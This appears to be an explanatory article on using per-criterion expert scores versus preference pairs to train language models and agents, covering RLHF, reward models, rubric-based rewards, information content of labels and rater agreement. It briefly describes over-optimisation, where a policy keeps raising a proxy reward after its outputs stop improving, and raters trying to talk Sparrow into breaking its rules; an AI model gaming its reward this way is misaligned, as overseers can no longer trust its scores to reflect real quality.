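# Per-criterion expert feedback as a training signal for language models and agents

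## What is per-criterion expert feedback, and where does it enter training?

In per-criterion expert feedback, a specialist such as a doctor, lawyer or accountant scores a language model's output separately on each of several named criteria and writes a reason for each score. A criterion is one aspect of the output to be judged, such as "cites the correct deadline". A set of criteria is called a rubric, a term from educational testing. Many rubrics also weight each criterion and describe what each score level means.

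Developers of chat assistants have mostly relied on raters who read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Per-criterion feedback records more about each answer. Developers use it to test models and, increasingly since 2025, to train them, although much of what is called "rubric" training involves no expert scoring.

### Training on human judgements

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a very large body of writing, but this doesn't teach it to follow instructions. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, people judge a sample of the model's outputs. Second, developers use those judgements to train a separate reward model, which can score outputs no person has seen. Third, they train the original model, called the policy in this role, to produce outputs that the reward model scores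 highly.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this recipe at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences from the rankings for some 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so at this stage human judgement reached the policy only through the reward model's score. This score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the rater's own verdict. A policy can keep raising the proxy after its outputs have stopped improving, a failure known as over-optimisation.

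The same approach works for an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking an action, such as running a search, and using the result to choose the next action. The record of every action, tool result and message in a run is called a trajectory.

Recent work often replaces the human rater during training with an AI grader, a language model that applies given criteria to an output. It also often uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Because each output counts only relative to the others in its group, developers often sample far more outputs per prompt than in earlier RLHF, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). These outputs are on-policy, meaning that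 the current version of the model produces them during training.

### The feedback record

An expert's judgement becomes usable data once it is recorded in fixed fields: the prompt, the output, the criterion, the score, the justification for the score and the rater. In an invented example, a small business asks an agent for a tax memo. The business is an S corporation, a kind of US company whose shareholders pay the tax on its profits, and its tax year is the calendar year. The owner wants to know when the federal return is due, how to get more time and what being late would cost. The agent searches the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website, opens several documents and writes the memo. A tax accountant then scores the memo from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria.

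| Criterion | Score | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the correct deadline | 0 | The memo gives April 15, the date for a C corporation; this client must file by March 15. |
| Supports its claims with sources | 1 | The extension and penalty rules cite the right IRS instructions, but the deadline cites those for another form. |
| Tells the client what to do next | 1 | It names Form 7004 for an extension but omits that the client must file it by the original deadline. |
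| Is clear to a reader without tax training | 2 | A business owner could follow every step without help. |

The accountant needs a second memo to express the same judgement as a preference pair. Memo B answers the same prompt with the correct date, but it cites nothing and buries the answer in jargon. The accountant still prefers B, because a client who trusts memo A will file a month late and pay a penalty for each shareholder. The record contains the prompt, the two memos and the label "B is better", but not the four scores or the reasons for them.

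On the same scale, memo B might score 2, 0, 1 and 0, a total of 3 against memo A's 4, so adding the scores would pick the memo that the accountant rejected. The preference reflects how much the deadline matters to the accountant, which unweighted scores leave out. Developers usually fit reward models to such preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between the reward model's scores for two outputs into a probability that a rater prefers one of them.

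Real datasets hold records of both kinds. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had human annotators rate two responses on five attributes each, then choose between them and justify the choice in writing. After filtering, 7,118 such pairs remained. The closest match to the accountant's table is *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Annotators with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent experience wrote around 15 to 60 criteria for each of 80 tasks. They then marked three models' responses Yes or No on every criterion, with a brief justification each time. This produced 7,347 human judgements and took 10 to 20 hours of expert time per task. *ProfBench* is a benchmark, so it documents the format and the expert time required, but not any effect on training.

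### What the expert does, and what a model does instead

An expert can write the criteria, score outputs against them, explain the scores, or correct the outputs. The ProfBench annotators did the first three. Each activity produces different data. Others can apply the accountant's criteria to future memos. A score applies to one memo, and a justification links that score to something in the text. If the accountant rewrites the memo with the right date and source, the model can imitate the corrected version, much like the answers that the InstructGPT contractors wrote.

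"Rubric-based training" often involves writing criteria but not having experts judge responses against them, because reinforcement learning requires too many judgements. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 sampled responses and 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. One pass over those prompts produces 320,000 responses and requires between 2.2 and 6.4 million judgements. No panel of physicians could supply that many, and nobody could score the responses beforehand because they are on-policy, meaning the model generates them as it trains. Criteria can be written before training and applied to each response as it is generated.

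For that reason, experts usually write the criteria and a model applies them. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote the criteria and an AI grader applies them. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces the grader's instructions, which supply one criterion per call and request an explanation and a yes or no. The model's output has the same fields as the accountant's record, so a score and a reason are not evidence that an expert gave either. *PRBench* (2025) provides expert-written criteria for law and finance, the fields relevant to the tax memo, for research on evaluation and reward modelling.

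Gunjal and colleagues went further in their main experiments, where one language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer and another applied them. The expert's only influence was through the reference answers, which the researchers treat as a proxy for expert supervision.

An arrangement from the investment firm Vanguard keeps the expert in for longer. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained the part of a search agent that rewrites a user's question before the search. Experts looked at roughly 100 rewrites and gave each a single score of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the documents it retrieved answered the question. They explained each score under four headings:

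- whether the rewrite kept the user's intent
- whether it kept the important names and numbers
- whether it made the question more specific
- whether it was well formed

The team turned those explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria and checked an AI grader's scores against the experts' labels. The grader then scored the rewrites during training. One pass through the 79,000 training questions, with eight rewrites each, produces 632,000 rewrites, over 6,000 times as many as the experts saw. Although the experts gave scores and explanations, every per-criterion score used to train the policy came from the grader. The training questions came from a public question-answering dataset, not from finance.

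### Holistic scores, graded dimensions and yes/no criteria

A holistic score rates the whole output with one number, as when Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate overall quality from 1 to 7. A graded dimension covers one aspect on a scale of several levels. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a 4 for correctness means the response is completely correct with no necessary detail missing, and a 2 means it mixes correct and incorrect information. A yes/no criterion is narrow enough that only two answers make sense. The accountant's "is clear to a reader without tax training" suits a graded scale, while "cites the correct deadline" suits a yes/no answer because a response can hardly meet it partway.

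Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write that yes/no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, and scales with described levels fall in between. Yes/no criteria can also be misread. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that a HealthBench criterion can carry negative points, in which case "met" means that the response committed the fault. The grader's instructions therefore say that a concise answer does not meet the criterion "is overly verbose".

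*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives the fullest classification so far. It defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that separate evaluators can check independently and reproducibly. It calls the three levels of detail holistic, analytic and atomic, and treats holistic scoring more as a precursor of rubrics than as a type of rubric.

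They also separate output-level criteria, which apply to the final answer, from process-level criteria, which apply to the steps behind it. An accountant can learn from the memo that the date is wrong, but has to read the trajectory to see the agent open the instructions for the wrong form.

Criteria also differ in where they come from. Task-grounded criteria come from the request itself, so a memo for this client must explain how to get more time. Knowledge-grounded criteria come from outside standards, here the tax rules that set the March 15 deadline. Behaviour-grounded criteria come from what models have done. For example, after several memos that confused the two types of corporation, the accountant might add a criterion for that mistake.

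Shan and Shao also distinguish constitutions from rubrics by scope. They use "constitution" for a set of principles that applies to every prompt, and "rubric" for criteria fitted to a particular prompt or field. Clarity could be a criterion in either, but the March deadline could only be in a rubric.

Neither of Chen and colleagues' axes shows who applied the criteria, so a physician's "yes" and a small model's "yes" go in the same cell. A reader has to check each study to tell which it was.

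### A short history

Comparison became the standard format in 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips. The raters were contractors given a sentence or two of instruction, not experts. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains and they were as useful for learning. They used a reward model because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to reward directly.

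The method then moved to text. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that early work on language models had people pick the best of four outputs, and that later work on summarisation settled on pairs. For InstructGPT, which followed in 2022, contractors also gave yes/no labels on eleven specific points, such as whether an output made up facts or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used those labels to evaluate the models but did not include them in the reward.

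DeepMind used such labels in the reward for its dialogue agent Sparrow the same year. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) sets out 23 rules for the agent, including "Do not offer financial advice". Paid raters each received one rule, tried to talk the agent into breaking it, and reported whether it had. The team trained one reward model to estimate the probability that a given rule had been broken and others on ordinary preferences, then trained the policy on the sum of their scores. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so. When the team trained on preferences alone, raters liked the answers more but the agent broke rules more often, which is fair evidence that the rule labels contained information the preference labels lacked. The raters were not specialists, though the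 researchers consulted a lawyer on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice.

The chip maker NVIDIA next used graded dimensions in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for which about 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each response independently of the others, which takes less work than comparing every pair, since four responses need four sets of ratings but six comparisons. The four narrower attributes together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. NVIDIA's later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead collected more than 40,000 comparisons, each with reasons of one or two sentences, and required annotators who judged science questions to have relevant degrees.

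Researchers turned to rubrics as rewards in 2025 and 2026. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, connects this to the success of verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Such checks are hard to cheat but do not exist for work like a tax memo, and rubrics with AI graders are an attempt to provide something similar. Chen and colleagues describe five phases: rubrics served mainly for evaluation until 2023, then guided alignment, then gave feedback on reasoning, then became rewards, and from 2026 models increasingly generate and revise their own. Sparrow does not fit this sequence well, because its reward already included rule-by-rule judgements in 2022. Still, the number of methods has grown recently, and 15 of the 19 in Shan and Shao's main table have a 2026 citation. The table sorts methods by domain, type of criteria, aggregation and training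 algorithm, and has no column for human raters.

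## What does it tell a learner that a preference pair does not?

Unlike a preference pair, per-criterion scores show where an output is strong or weak, and by how much, so a developer can reweight the criteria without going back to the expert. But experts often agree more when they compare outputs than when they score them, and a choice between outputs can reflect qualities that no criterion names. It is still unknown which format trains a better model for the same amount of expert time.

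### What a reward model learns from a pair

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives every output a single number, its reward. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B to the same prompt, and write r(A) and r(B) for their rewards. The rater perceives each reward with some random error and picks the answer that seems better at the time. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, show that if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of picking A is:

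P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(A) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The S-shaped function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model until the raters' actual choices become likely. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is:

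loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on a preference pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Each update raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the other's. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has little effect.

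The loss for a preference pair depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a pair cannot show whether both memos were excellent or both were poor. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report that rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard test, and could be interpreted only by comparison with rewards for other answers to the same prompt. They also trained a model to predict 0-to-4 ratings. Its scores had a fixed meaning, so a developer could use them to discard every answer below, say, 3. The lack of a fixed baseline does no harm when choosing among answers to one prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves the ranking of models unchanged.

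The more serious loss is of the individual criterion scores. If an output's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, a preference for B shows only that B has the higher sum. In the tax example, memo B scored 2 points higher than memo A on the deadline but 1 lower on sources and 2 lower on clarity, so the accountant's preference for B implies only that the weight of the deadline is greater than the weight of clarity plus half the weight of sources.

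A large set of pairs can make up for some of the missing detail. After thousands of comparisons, a reward model may learn that raters prefer memos with correct dates, but only if correct dates vary separately from everything else. If the memos with correct dates are also longer, the pairs fit a preference for length equally well, whereas a score on the deadline criterion shows directly that the rater was judging the dates.

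### How many bits each label can carry

Information theory measures a label by how far it narrows down the possibilities. A choice between two outputs has two outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Scoring one output from 0 to 4 on three criteria allows 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible records, and log₂ 125 is about 7 bits. Scoring both outputs in a pair could therefore supply about 14 bits, compared with 1 for the preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* uses a six-step scale of preference strength, from "much better" for one output to "much better" for the other, which raises the limit for a preference to about 2.6 bits per pair.

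These are upper bounds. Reaching 7 bits would require independent criteria and an expert who uses all five levels equally often and never makes a mistake.

Scores on different criteria are usually correlated, as they were in the first HelpSteer dataset. Suppose completeness gets the same score as correctness in 80% of outputs, and otherwise gets any of the other four scores with equal probability. A learner that already has the correctness score then gains 1.1 bits from the completeness score, instead of the 2.3 it would gain if the two were independent. If clarity follows correctness in the same way, the three scores together hold about 4.6 bits.

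Errors further reduce the information in both pair labels and scores. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three human experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. If all experts err independently and at the same rate, about 17% of labels are wrong, and a single label carries only about a third of a bit about which output is better. As a hypothetical comparison, if a five-level score is right 60% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other four levels, it carries 0.55 bits, so three scores carry about 1.7. Under these assumptions, the advantage of three scores over one pair label falls from seven to one to about five to one. This ratio doesn't account for correlated criteria or the extra time that scoring takes.

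Some of the remaining bits may not help a learner choose between outputs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers score legal documents of different quality against rubrics written by other legal experts. About three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons between documents were ties. A tie may show that both documents met the criterion or that both failed it, but it gives no reason to prefer either one.

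### Changing the weights later

Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness, 1 for completeness and 3 for clarity, while answer B scores 2, 4 and 3. Which answer is preferred depends on how the criteria are weighted.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on completeness | Weight on clarity | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 | B |

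Both answers score 3 on clarity, so clarity doesn't affect which one wins. With the weight on clarity fixed at 0.1, the winner changes when the weight on correctness drops below 0.54.

A developer might have good reason to make that change. Suppose an accounting firm starts having a person check every figure before a memo goes out. Errors in the memo now do less damage, while omissions, which are harder to spot, matter more. If the firm kept the scores, it can recompute every total in seconds and train again. But if it kept only the label "A is better", that label is now wrong and the firm has no scores to correct it with. The firm also can't tell which of its other labels are now wrong, so an expert has to look at the pairs again.

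Reweighting only works for criteria that someone scored. If tone turns out to matter and no criterion covered it, the expert has to review the outputs again, just as with preference pairs.

### What disappears when ratings become pairs

Developers often create this problem themselves by collecting ratings and then reducing them to pairs. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens with UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. A language model, not a human expert, rated each response from 1 to 5 for overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make pairs, developers compare either the overall ratings or the averages of the other four, and keep only which response scored higher. Two responses rated 1 and 5 therefore get the same label as two rated 2 and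 3. Averaging also hides why a response won, so a win on truthfulness looks the same as a win on helpfulness. The paper's reward model, ArmoRM, avoids both problems by learning the ratings separately.

Training on pairs can still take the size of the difference into account. Amini and colleagues did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. They subtract an offset from the gap inside the loss, and the offset grows with the difference between the two ratings. If the offset were half that difference, a pair rated 5 and 1 would need a gap of 2 to reach the loss that ordinary DPO gives at a gap of zero, and a pair rated 3 and 2 would need a gap of only 0.5. In a test on summaries that people had scored for quality, the model trained with the offset beat human-written summaries more often, on average, than the one trained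 with ordinary DPO. Across their tasks, the benefit was clearest when there were few pairs. These results support keeping the size of a preference, but the summary experiment used one quality score per summary, so it did not test the value of separate criteria.

Ratings also miss distinctions that direct comparison picks up. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, human annotators who gave two responses the same helpfulness score consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure overstates the conflict, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other counts as a disagreement, and the disagreements tended to involve responses of similar quality. But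 some disagreements were substantive. In certain cases, people rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw both together.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Pairs also leave out how much one prompt matters compared with another. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. One gives safer medical advice on the first, and the other has better spelling on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the spelling. They would produce the same preference data, so any training method would give them the same model, which would be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no method can always find the developer's preferred model from pairs alone.

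Whitfill and Slocum give two objections to inferring the size of a preference from how often raters choose each answer, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Raters would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost every time, so the frequencies would look the same. And most datasets compare any two answers only once, which gives no frequency to use.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how large the damage can be. It treats a trained model as a set of strategies plus a rule for choosing among them. Suppose the model has three strategies but cannot tell three types of question apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The numbers below are illustrative but follow the structure of the paper's own example.

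| Strategy | Value on question 1 | Value on question 2 | Value on question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total but never comes first. Standard RLHF in effect gives each strategy points for its rank on each question, and by that count A beats C by 4 points to 3. The researchers prove that, for any model and any training method, there is some set of values for which even unlimited, error-free preference pairs lead to a bad result. The best available model can be better by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. They argue that this disadvantages cautious strategies such as double-checking, because these rarely give the best answer to a particular question but seldom fail badly.

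Both proofs cover only the worst case, and neither shows that criterion scores solve the problem. Scores solve it only if a point is worth the same on every prompt, and Whitfill and Slocum note that a 5 on an ordinary rating scale is not five times as good as a 1. The accountant's 0 for a wrong deadline is the same number as a 0 for muddled prose, but the two faults do very different amounts of harm. Scores help with trade-offs between prompts only when someone also sets weights that reflect that harm.

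### The case for pairs

Suppose one accountant is generous and adds a point to every score. The extra point looks like better work in a set of scores, but it cancels when two pieces of that accountant's work are compared, because (r(A) + 1) − (r(B) + 1) = r(A) − r(B). An accountant who only compares answers also doesn't need to know what a 3 looks like, so nobody has to write descriptions of each level or train raters to apply them.

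Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared human experts' scores with their pairwise preferences. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each aspect. Although they had reference paintings for each score level, their average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.65. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings on the same aspects. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for scores. When the researchers converted the scores into choices between the same pairs, all five experts in a category agreed on 29% of the pairs, against 42% for direct comparisons.

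The experts in this study compared paintings on one aspect at a time. Whether experts compare or score is therefore a separate choice from whether they judge several criteria or give one overall judgement. An accountant could say which of two memos is better on the deadline, which on sources and which on clarity. That would remove the effect of the accountant's leniency and still show where each memo falls short of the other, but not whether either was good enough to send. To recover an absolute scale, Zhao and colleagues took the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on most and used them as fixed points. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores then gave nearly identical results, with an average difference of 0.16 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

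Comparison took about 108 of the 115 hours that the experts spent. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's. Three experts' scores took about an hour and a half in total and produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full panel's scores. The two correlations are measured against different panels' rankings, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that scoring may have been a better use of the experts' time.

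Pairs can also reflect qualities that nobody has named. A partner in a law firm may recognise a persuasive brief without being able to list in advance what makes it persuasive, and a rubric can only reward what is on the list. But a choice can also reflect qualities that nobody wants to reward, such as length, and it's impossible to tell from the label which kind of quality decided it.

### Studies that compared the two directly

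Two comparisons from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have overtaken the ones they used and neither included per-criterion scores from experts. The contract annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* both rated and compared the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could train separate reward models on the ratings and the comparisons, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested these models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each involve picking the better of two responses.

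| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Pairs, direction only | 91.5 |
| Pairs, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted pairs | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Plain pairs did worst, but accounting for the strength of each preference in the loss closed most of the gap. The four extra attributes did not help, although RewardBench only tests whether a model picks the better response, not whether it can identify why that response is better. Using both kinds of data gave the best result. The annotators rated both responses before choosing, which may have made their choices more careful. The study matched the responses across formats but did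 not control for the annotators' time.

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared "coarse" and "fine" feedback on images generated from text. The coarse signal was an average of human satisfaction scores, not a set of preference pairs. The fine signal was a set of AI-generated labels on up to twelve attributes, such as brightness or whether the image showed the right objects. A reward model trained on the coarse signal alone predicted people's satisfaction better than one that used the attributes. The researchers then asked three people about each of 194 pairs of images on which the two reward models strongly disagreed. They favoured the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the fine model's 24.9%, and were unsure 49.5% of the time.

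A second experiment suggests why. Collins and colleagues artificially defined a good image using three known attributes. Training on those three attributes now beat training on the overall verdict. Adding other attributes gave little benefit, and using only the wrong ones made the results much worse. Criteria help, then, when the judgement depends on them. However, in the human tests, comparing images on eight attributes one after another took about three and a half times as long as making one overall comparison.

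*JudgmentBench* is the strongest recent comparison of rubric scores and pairwise preferences, because human experts provided both. The researchers prompted a language model to answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers each alternated between scoring one task's answers against a rubric and comparing the next task's answers in pairs, which produced about 1,500 judgements of each kind. When comparing pairs, the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while their rubric totals were higher for that answer 54.2% of the time. After the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements for each task, the correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one answer took 4.7.

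Length explains part of this result. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker ones to be longer instead and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length. Without that share, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, close to the uncorrected figure for rubrics. This correction may be too large, since a thorough legal answer often has to be long. The rubrics may also have poorly matched the differences that the researchers built into the answers, such as depth of analysis and willingness to take a position. Yang and colleagues test how well lawyers can rank answers but do not train a model on either kind of judgement, so a learner might still gain more from the detail in the rubric scores.

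Whitfill and Slocum come closest to a training comparison at equal labelling time. They asked five labellers, who were not domain experts, how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. Models trained on the amounts and models trained on the choices gave the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When the pairs that labellers cared about most were given more weight, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, the model trained on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The amounts therefore directed training towards the more important improvements for a small increase in labelling time. But each amount is one number for a whole pair, so the study does not test separate criteria.

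*AIR* (2025) compared ways of labelling data with a language model as the only judge. Training results were better when the model scored each response on its own than when it compared responses or followed more complex guidelines. Comparison had the advantage with the lawyers and the painting specialists, but how a model judges best is weak evidence about how an expert does.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that gave experts equal time for per-criterion scoring and for comparison, then trained a model on each set of judgements. The public data from *JudgmentBench* would allow a version of this test because they include both kinds of judgement from the same group of lawyers on the same tasks, and record how long the lawyers took.

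## How is the feedback collected, and how far do experts agree?

To collect expert feedback, developers recruit specialists, give them guidelines and a scale, practise with them on examples, have each one score alone, and review the results. The specialists' level of agreement varies widely. Experts in finance and science agree almost perfectly on whether a report meets a narrow criterion, while psychiatrists hardly agree on whether a chatbot has made the limits of its role clear. Adding raters makes an average more stable but can't settle disagreement about what a good answer is.

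### From recruitment to a reviewed score

Developers often hire experts through a vendor. Wang and colleagues collected the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* through two vendors, using Scale AI for general, science and coding questions and Translated for questions in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for such work, directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest models.

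For *ProfBench*, Wang and colleagues worked with 38 annotators from eight countries, with an average of five years of experience after their highest degree. Candidates had to pass a test on their field and the annotation task. To keep the tasks varied, the researchers limited each annotator to five of the 80.

The benchmark took 800 to 1,600 hours of expert time in total, or roughly 7 to 13 minutes per judgement, including the time spent writing the tasks and criteria. Hourly pay often exceeded that of a full-time job in the same field. Scoring short texts against an existing rubric costs far less. For *iRULER*, a study of a tool that gives writers feedback against a rubric, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) paid two university writing tutors $70.50 each to score 60 short essays on four criteria. That is about $1.18 per essay, or 29 cents per criterion score.

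Guidelines cover what annotators should look for and which tools they may use. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* annotators had to mark down responses in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments to be readable. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. *ProfBench* also banned language models at every stage.

Experts who give scores also need an anchored scale, which describes what each score means. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists scored chatbot responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors. On the boundaries factor, a 1 meant the response gave orders or posed as a licensed clinician, and a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed.

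Anchors can be much more specific than this. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test that scores each step an agent takes, uses different anchors for every task. In one that involves reconciling a company's sales records, an agent earns a top efficiency score for reading all three files in one call and a bottom score for taking ten or more steps when three or four would do.

Next, the raters calibrate by scoring practice examples, comparing their answers and discussing the differences. Jafari and colleagues spent 90 minutes on this, while the ClawTrack annotators practised on five steps. This training may also affect how people use a scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI's annotators mostly expressed clear preferences, while Translated's more often said that one response was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently,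 although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

Each expert then scores the output alone, ideally without knowing which model wrote it. If experts could see one another's scores, their agreement would not show that they had reached the same judgement independently.

The last step is review, which can mean checking the work or filtering the data. In *ProfBench*, a reviewer had to approve each stage (the prompt, then the criteria, then the scores) before the annotator could move on. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even well-qualified specialists often fail to write a usable criterion on the first try.

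*HelpSteer3-Preference* relied more on filtering. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses, rated their preference on a six-point scale and gave a short reason, but did not score separate criteria. Wang and colleagues dropped any pair for which an annotator said neither response was valid. They kept the three annotations that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

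### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but raters can often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 and 0 mean the same things, also works for scales with several levels, where a small difference between ratings should count as less disagreement than a large one.

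Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference for the medical benchmark HealthBench. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a response met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same response on the same criterion, and they agreed in 77.5% of cases. But the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering "met" at random at that rate would agree in 65% of cases. By this calculation, kappa is only about 0.36.

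*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues calculated it after filtering the annotations to keep those that agreed most, which raises agreement even if nobody's judgement has improved. If five people guessed between two options, at least three would always match, so keeping three matching answers would produce perfect agreement. The effect must be weaker here, with six options and sometimes only three annotators, but the 0.890 still can't show how often the specialists agreed before filtering.

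For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. The rest comes from some raters being more generous than others, and from everything else, such as slips or a rater's particular reaction to one output. Writing V for variance:

ICC = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(raters) + V(everything else)]

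Suppose two accountants score three memos for clarity. One gives them 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 2, 3 and 4. The variance is 1 for the memos, 0.5 for the accountants and 0 for everything else, so the ICC is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The accountants rank the memos identically, but the one-point difference still counts as disagreement because this version of the ICC measures whether one rater's score could replace another's.

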